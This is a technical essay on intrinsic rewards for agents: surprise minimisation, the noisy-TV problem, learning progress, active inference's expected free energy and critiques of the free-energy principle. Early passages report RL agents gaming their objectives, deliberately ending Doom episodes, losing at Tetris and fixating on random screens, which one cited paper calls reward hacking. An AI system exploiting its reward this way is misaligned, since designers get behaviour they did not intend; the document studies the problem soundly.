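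Even in the unstable games, the agents found equivalents of the dark room, easy ways to make their observations predictable. In *Doom*, they learned to end the episode as fast as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting state, until the researchers made them invulnerable. In *Tetris*, they learned to lose by stacking pieces in one tower, until the researchers made the game restart within the same episode. The useful behaviour therefore depended on the researchers blocking these easier options. Seeking predictability also gave agents little reason to explore. In a maze with pursuers, they reached the safe room only when they received an extra reward for visiting new places.

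Berseth and colleagues also gave an agent a goal by putting invented observations in its record in advance. When they started the Tetris record with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its pieces to resemble one. The invented observations worked as preferences, as an animal's inherited model does in Friston's reply.

A designer can also add a reward for predictability to an agent's ordinary reward. If the added reward has weight α, an agent with accurate models leaves the dark room only if the street offers more than 3α in other rewards. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) found that a weight of about 0.12 worked best in a simulation of energy pricing, where the added reward made energy use steadier.

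Che and colleagues tested language models on household chores. Rewarding matches with unrelated observations raised success in single attempts almost as much as rewarding correct predictions, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting prediction for the improvement.

### Paying for surprise

Agents that seek novelty often have the opposite reward, surprisal, which averages H(P) + D(P||Q). Learning removes the divergence but leaves the entropy, so a trained agent keeps receiving 3 bits a moment on the street and nothing in the dark room. A screen of static with 200 black or white pixels gives it even more, 200 bits a frame. Researchers call this attraction to noise the noisy-TV problem. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber recalls that his first curious systems, in 1990, were rewarded for prediction error, on the optimistic assumption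 that a large error meant there was something to learn.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a noisy TV in a simulated maze. The TV drastically slowed the agents' learning, although some still learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training. One of the methods they tested was meant to avoid such traps by measuring prediction errors only on features of the scene that the agent can affect, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains. But an agent with a remote control can affect the TV. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) considers a screen that shows a new random image whenever the agent takes a certain action, and calls the resulting behaviour reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend.

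### Paying for learning

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. Let Q be the agent's model before an update and Q′ its model afterwards. If both models face the same fresh observations, the average drop in surprisal is

$$\big[H(P)+D(P\|Q)\big]-\big[H(P)+D(P\|Q')\big] = D(P\|Q)-D(P\|Q').$$

The entropy cancels. The table compares the three rewards, in bits, for an agent that observes one thing. The last column gives the sum of all the improvements, and the other two give the reward per observation.

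| What the agent watches | Reward for success | Reward for error | Total reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar darkness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise with known probabilities | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| A fixed cycle of eight sights, not yet learned | −3, rising to 0 | 3, falling to 0 | 3 |

Schmidhuber therefore calls both the dark room and the screen of static boring. A 1995 variant sets the reward equal to the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. In the example of the drawer with two bent coins, the first toss gives a reward of 0.531 bits. The total reward over all tosses is at most 1 bit on average, because learning which coin it is provides only 1 bit of information. An agent rewarded by surprisal would keep receiving an average of 0.469 bits per toss after it had identified the coin.

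A reward for progress counts each regularity only once, so the agent has to keep finding or creating new ones. Schmidhuber sees this as the common source of science, art and jokes. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a regularity is useful. An agent can gain over 3,300 bits of reward by returning to the same page of 1,000 random digits until it has memorised it, but only 1 bit by learning which of two mushrooms is poisonous.

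An agent can also gain reward by forgetting. Suppose its memory has room for only one of two cycles. If progress counts only for the cycle it is watching, the agent can alternate between them and earn the full reward each time for relearning. Schmidhuber's version discourages this because it measures how well the agent compresses its whole history, so forgetting the first cycle lowers the reward by as much as relearning it raises it.

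The cancellation also fails if the agent measures its progress on the observation it has just learned from. Suppose it has seen five heads in ten tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability of heads as (n + 1)/(t + 2), or one half. If the next toss is heads, the estimate rises to 7/13. This lowers the surprisal of that toss by 0.107 bits, although the model has become slightly less accurate. The agent therefore still receives a small reward for observing noise, but the reward shrinks as it sees more tosses.

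*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares several of these rewards in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels, which stays the same in one half of the grid and is replaced by a new random picture on every visit in the other half. An agent moves around for 35,000 steps while its model learns to predict the picture in each cell. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual pixels, not surprisal. A model that has learned nothing and guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07.

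Their own reward is the current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain after training. A second network learns this estimate alongside the model. As in learning progress, the subtraction removes the noise, but the agent is rewarded for how much it still has to learn about a cell rather than how much it learned from the last update. They derive this reward from the model's total improvement on everything the agent has seen. If future rewards count as much as present ones, each visit contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training. The table gives the final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

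| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Progress on the latest observation | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error above the estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error soon spent all its time among the random pictures and learned essentially nothing. The agent rewarded for progress on the latest observation did worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in a measurement based on one sample, and add that this reward gives the agent no credit for keeping what it already knows. With their own reward, the agent spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for the agent that moved at random.

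Random movement is unusually effective in this grid because it has no obstacles, so the ranking could change in a larger world where an agent has to search for things to learn. The experiment also doesn't test whether a better model would help the agent earn any other reward, since the final error measures only how well the agent knows the pictures, which have no other use.

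## Active inference, where preferences are written as predictions

An animal whose model never changes acts as if the model were a goal. In active inference, the account of action that Friston and colleagues built on the free-energy principle, the model is explicitly a goal. Instead of a separate reward function, agents have a target distribution T that gives high probability to the observations they prefer, and they choose plans they predict will lead to those observations. As with the controller, this amounts to a reward of ln T(o) for an observation o. But these agents also value information for its own sake, which can change what they choose. Logarithms in this section are natural.

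### How an agent scores a plan

The agent can't see the state of the world, s, directly. For each plan π, its model gives a probability Q(s | π) to each state and a probability Q(o | s) to each observation in that state. The expected free energy of the plan is

$$G(\pi)=\sum_{o,s}Q(o,s\mid\pi)\big[\ln Q(s\mid\pi)-\ln T(o)-\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi)\big],$$

and the agent picks the plan with the lowest G. The last two terms come from a deliberately biased model, T(o)Q(s | o, π). It combines the observations the agent wants with the agent's ordinary inferences about what would cause them.

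The other two logarithms compare the agent's belief about the state before and after the observation. Their average is a KL divergence, so

$$G(\pi)=-\sum_o Q(o\mid\pi)\ln T(o)\;-\;\sum_o Q(o\mid\pi)\,D\big(Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big).$$

A plan therefore scores well if it makes preferred observations likely, or if the agent expects to change its beliefs a lot by following it. The second sum is the expected information gain, which equals the mutual information between state and observation under the agent's model.

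Suppose an agent faces two slot machines. One pays a prize 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can play a machine or read a sign that names the better one. Its T assigns probability 0.5 to a prize, 0.1 to no prize and 0.2 to each of the sign's two possible messages.

| | Expected ln T(o) | Expected information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a machine | −1.498 | 0.193 | 1.305 |
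| Read the sign | −1.609 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

If the agent considered only its preferences, it would play. The information term makes it read the sign instead. Playing is also informative, because a win suggests that the agent has found the better machine, but reading the sign removes all doubt.

### Where the information term comes from

The usual argument for this formula is that an agent that minimises free energy now must also expect to minimise it in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that this argument leads to a different formula. Variational free energy compares the agent's belief after an observation with its model. Keeping that form for a future observation, and using the biased model T(o, s), gives

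$$\sum_{o,s}Q(o,s\mid\pi)\big[\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln T(o,s)\big].$$

This formula uses the belief after the observation, while expected free energy uses Q(s | π), the belief before it. The two formulas differ by exactly the expected information gain, so the drive to explore is added to free energy and does not follow from minimising it.

Millidge and colleagues add that the natural extension discourages exploration, because it splits into an accuracy term and a penalty for changing beliefs. This is true if the accuracy term stays the same. But if the biased model is T(o)Q(s | o, π), as above, the beliefs cancel and only the average of −ln T(o) remains. Greater accuracy then exactly offsets the penalty, so the agent is indifferent to information and plays a machine.

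Millidge and colleagues instead propose minimising D(Q(o, s | π) || T(o, s)), the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it wants. This objective contains the same information term and has a clearer justification. It also requires two models, an accurate one for inference and a biased copy that expresses the goal. Millidge and colleagues consider having both models an advantage, since an agent with only a biased model would struggle to make accurate predictions.

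Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) defend expected free energy with a derivation from physics in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. They assume that the agent is "precise", meaning that the full history of its surroundings, s, determines both what it observes, o, and what it does, a. When a and o fit the history, P(s | a) = P(s)/P(a) and P(s, o) = P(s). With P(s, o) as the preferences, the expected free energy of an action is −ln P(a), so the actions the agent is most likely to take have the lowest expected free energy.

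In this derivation, however, the agent's preferences are the distribution of what happens to it, averaged over its own actions. Someone who usually drinks too much on a night out would therefore count as preferring to drink too much. The result describes what an agent tends to do, but it doesn't show that an agent with independently chosen goals should use the same formula.

### Evidence and divergence objectives

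In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021), an "evidence" objective maximises the expected value of ln T(o), and a "divergence" objective minimises D(Q(o | π) || T(o)). They differ by the entropy of the observations, as they did for the controller. When there is a hidden state, this entropy has two parts:

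$$H(O)=I(S;O)+H(O\mid S).$$

The entropy of the observations has two parts. The mutual information is how much the observations reveal about the state, and the rest is noise that would remain even if the agent knew the state. Each objective starts from the average of −ln T(o) and subtracts a different amount of this entropy.

| What the agent minimises | Entropy it subtracts | Play a machine | Read the sign |
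|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence objective, sign reversed | none | 1.498 | 1.609 |
| Expected free energy | information | 1.305 | 0.916 |
| Divergence objective | information and noise | 0.805 | 0.916 |

The agent with the divergence objective plays a machine because the result is as unpredictable as the sign, and the objective rewards all unpredictability equally. The alternative that Millidge and colleagues proposed in 2020 reduces to the divergence objective when the biased model is T(o)Q(s | o, π). They call it a relatively straightforward replacement for expected free energy, but the two can lead to different decisions.

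The 2021 paper also uses the divergence objective to explain probability matching, which psychologists often observe. If one option wins 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse one about one time in ten, which cuts their success rate from 90% to 82%. The explanation depends on whether T is a distribution over choices or over results. An agent would match probabilities if T gave 0.9 to choosing the better option. But if T gave 0.9 to winning, the agent could match it only by always choosing the better option.

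Hafner and colleagues use a more general version of the divergence objective. It covers everything the agent senses and represents, and it takes averages under P, not Q. For an agent with no internal variables, the objective is D(P||T), and minimising it favours unpredictable inputs as well as preferred ones. To recover plain reward maximisation, they choose T(x) = P(x)e^{r(x)}, where r(x) is the reward for an input x. The log-ratio of P to T is then −r(x), so the bonus for unpredictability disappears and the divergence is minus the expected reward.

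This target is no longer a fixed goal, since it changes with the agent's behaviour. It also works only because the framework allows targets whose probabilities don't add up to 1. If they had to add up to 1, every outcome the agent could make certain would have a divergence of zero, however bad it was.

Internal variables add information terms to the objective. If the variables are beliefs about hidden states, the agent seeks observations that are informative about those states. If the variables are the agent's own actions, it can seek influence over what it senses, which researchers call empowerment.

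### What information is worth to a good planner

An agent that plans perfectly needs no bonus for information, because it already counts the rewards that information will bring later. The table gives the expected total of ln T(o) for three kinds of agent at the slot machines, with one move and with two.

| How the agent plans | One move | Two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | −1.498 | −2.624 |
| As if it would learn nothing on the way | −1.498 | −2.706 |
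| By expected free energy | −1.609 | −2.624 |

With two moves, the perfect planner reads the sign and then plays the better machine. The planner that ignores future learning plays at once. It still learns from the result, staying with a machine that wins and switching from one that loses, so it wins its second play 68% of the time, compared with 80% for the perfect planner. The agent that uses expected free energy reads the sign in both cases, which is the best first move if it can then act on what it reads and otherwise wastes the move.

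*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) generalises the comparison. The usual form of expected free energy also leaves out how later beliefs will depend on earlier observations, and the information term makes up for this only partly and crudely. With two moves, the best-scoring plan at the slot machines is to read the sign twice, because the formula counts the same information both times. The agent avoids this mistake only because it makes a new plan after the first reading.

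Wei proves an upper limit on how much reward each of the two imperfect planners can lose, and the limit is lower for the one that uses expected free energy. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, and the improvement can be slight. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the part of the limit that comes from ignoring future learning is only about 1% lower with the information term. The proof also assumes that every observation provides at least 2 nats of information. This requires a hidden state with at least eight possible values and something new to learn at every step, so the theorem doesn't cover the slot machines.

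Wei also assumes that preferences are strong enough to keep information from distracting the agent. If T(o) is proportional to e^{αR(o)}, where R is the reward, the information term has a weight of 1/α relative to the reward. Changing α didn't affect which action was best for the controller, but it does here. With one move, the agent reads the useless sign unless its designer multiplies its log-preferences by about 4.5.

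A newer version, sophisticated inference, does account for future learning but keeps the information bonus. Wei points out that this version would plan perfectly without the bonus, so it is no longer an approximation to perfect planning.

### Which formulas agree, and which preferences they allow

Authors write expected free energy in several ways. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, compare four of them. One is the formula above, with its preference and information terms. It always equals

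$$D\big(Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,T(o)\big)+\sum_s Q(s\mid\pi)\,H\big(Q(o\mid s)\big),$$

which the literature calls risk plus ambiguity. Ambiguity is the noise from the previous table. The other two formulas equal each other and express preferences over states, replacing the risk with D(Q(s | π) || T(s)). If the target and the model agree about how states produce observations, these formulas are never smaller than the first two. All four are equal if each observation identifies the state exactly.

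An agent's behaviour can depend on whether its preferences are about its observations or about the state of the world. Suppose an agent wants a warm room but its thermometer shows random readings. If its preferences are about the readings, heating the room doesn't change its score. If they are about the room's temperature, it turns on the heater.

Requiring the target and the model to agree in this way, as Da Costa and colleagues also do, restricts which preferences an agent can have. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, which we can interpret as a thermometer that is right 60% of the time. It shows "warm" 60% of the time in a room that is always warm and 40% of the time in a room that is always cold, so only targets between 40% and 60% are consistent with the model. A target of seeing "warm" 80% of the time would require a probability of 2 for the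 warm state and −1 for the cold state, which is impossible.

The preprint presented this as a general limit on preferences over observations. In the 2026 version, Champion and colleagues limit it to agents that need preferences over both states and observations, and stress that programs using only one kind of preference work well. They also find that only the formulas based on states have a published justification, although they can recover all four formulas only from the definition based on observations.

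### When the model is wrong

The agent calculates G entirely from Q and T. The decompositions follow from algebra, so they hold for any Q, but they describe what the agent expects rather than what will happen.

A version of the square-root bound still limits the loss in a single decision. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest values of ln T(o), and let d be the largest divergence D(P(o | π) || Q(o | π)) for any available plan. Using the same addition and subtraction as for the planner with a learned model,

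$$\text{regret}\;\le\;R\sqrt{2d}+I_Q,$$

where regret is measured in ln T(o) and I_Q is the information gain that the agent predicts for its chosen plan. The last term remains even when the model is perfect, because the agent may give up that much reward for information. If T gives any possible observation zero probability, R is infinite and the bound is useless.

Over many steps, the guarantees are much weaker. Wei's theorem about expected free energy assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities. One of the lemmas behind it does allow for errors in both the model and the reward. The model's contribution to the maximum loss is

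$$\frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\bar D}.$$

Here D̄ is the average of D(P||Q) over the situations that the best policy reaches, R_max is the largest absolute reward, and C limits how much more often the agent visits a situation than the best policy does. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and C at its minimum of 1, the guarantee is informative only if D̄ is below about 0.00005 nats. If the agent visits situations that the best policy never reaches, no finite C exists and there is no guarantee.

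A wrong model can also make the agent value information that doesn't exist. If the sign at the slot machines is random but the agent believes it is reliable, an agent with two moves reads the sign, becomes certain, and then wins only half the time. It expected a total reward of −2.624 but averages −3.107, which is 0.401 less than it would have averaged by playing twice. Its beliefs changed by the predicted 0.693 nats, but not toward the truth. Expected information gain measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change, which is the same as learning only if its model of its information sources is right.

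The opposite error is harder to correct. If the agent is wrongly certain that the left machine is better, it expects to learn nothing from the sign and has no reason to read it. The information term gives the agent a reason to investigate only what is uncertain under its model.

Hafner and colleagues avoid some of these problems by defining their divergence under P, so that an agent can estimate it from real experience. But an agent has no experience of plans it has never tried, so it still needs a model to evaluate them.

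### Should beliefs and preferences be separate?

Older papers on active inference often use one symbol, P(o), both for the observations an agent prefers and for those its model predicts. Champion and colleagues point out in a preprint that predictions change with new evidence, while preferences usually stay the same. The dispute is about whether an agent could use a single distribution for both.

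Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues (2020), in *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing*, argue that predictive processing can't explain why emotionally significant things draw our attention. They imagine someone who walks a dog past the same house every day. One morning a Doberman rushes at the fence, barking, and from then on the walker always checks the fence, though the Doberman is rarely there. According to predictive processing, attention goes to the signals that the brain expects to be most reliable. Ransom and colleagues reply that the walker watches the fence because of what is at stake, however likely the Doberman is to be there. They trace the problem to replacing the cost function with prior probabilities, so that an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its prior probability.

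In an online discussion of the paper, someone gave the example of rustling grass, which is usually the wind but might be a lion. Suppose the chance of a lion is 1%, and the agent loses 1 unit of reward if it runs away and 1,000 if it stays and there is a lion. Staying then loses 10 units on average, so running is better. An agent that acts only on the most likely explanation would stay. To make it run, its designer would have to raise its probability of a lion above 50%, which would spoil its other plans that involve walking through grass.

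An agent with separate distributions avoids this problem, because its Q can give the lion a probability of 1% while its T makes being caught extremely improbable. The example is therefore a problem for a single distribution but not for expected free energy. The argument about attention is harder to answer, because a rule based only on reliability can't take T into account. Ransom and colleagues reject three proposals for adding emotion to the theory. *Affect-congruent attention modulates generalized reward expectations* also treats the effect as a challenge to predictive processing, but notes that recent reinforcement-learning models of emotion don't predict it either.

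Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, argues more broadly that the principle is a tautology, so anything it implies can be derived without it. He thinks it is worth using only if it makes thinking easier, and he finds that it makes thinking harder. For example, a thermostat can be described as "predicting" a constant temperature, which the heater then makes true. But if the heater starts only when two thermostats both call for heat, it is much easier to work out what happens by thinking about feedback.

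Byrnes also argues that learning to predict and learning to act require different algorithms. After a wrong prediction, the agent observes what it should have predicted, but after a failed action, it doesn't observe which action would have been better. One equation can cover both kinds of learning, but using one obscures a difference that matters for understanding the brain. In a later addition, he points out that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. For example, a hungry person adrift in a lifeboat wants a meal but doesn't expect one.

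*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) answers each section of Byrnes's post and finds none of its arguments both valid and strong. The reply's author doubts that active inference can be a general theory of agency, but thinks it could still be useful, as Newtonian mechanics is. In another exchange, *I don’t get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you for understanding the DishBrain experiment?*, a defender explains that "belief" is a purely technical term for a probability distribution, and a goal is a distribution over future observations. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston likewise notes that the founding papers often use phrases such as "as if" and "appears to".

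These replies deal with the lifeboat example, because a meal can have a low probability under Q and a high one under T without contradiction. But they do so by accepting the separation the critics asked for. They also don't answer Byrnes's point about algorithms, because saying that a system acts "as if" it were predicting doesn't specify how it learns.

### Which decision theory does predictive processing imply?

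Wentworth asked other researchers this question, and also which goals could be built into a world model without breaking it. One response described an agent that assumes it will succeed, then does whatever it would most probably have done if it had succeeded. Suppose the agent needs $200 for rent. It can press a button that pays $200 one time in sixteen, or fill in a lottery ticket whose winning numbers it knows. An agent that fills in tickets at random would enter those numbers one time in a million.

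If the agent is initially as likely to press the button as to fill in a ticket, then, given success, it is 62,500 times as likely to have pressed the button. It therefore gambles, even though it knows how to win for certain. Each time it assumes success again, starting from the updated probabilities, the button becomes sixteen times less likely relative to the winning ticket. After five rounds the two are about equally likely, and after more the agent almost always enters the winning numbers. Repeated indefinitely, the procedure becomes the same as maximising the chance of success.

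Another participant concluded that predictive processing is compatible with many decision theories. The slot machine example supports this view. Two agents with the same predictions and preferences acted differently, one playing a machine and the other reading the sign, only because they counted different amounts of the entropy of their observations as reward.
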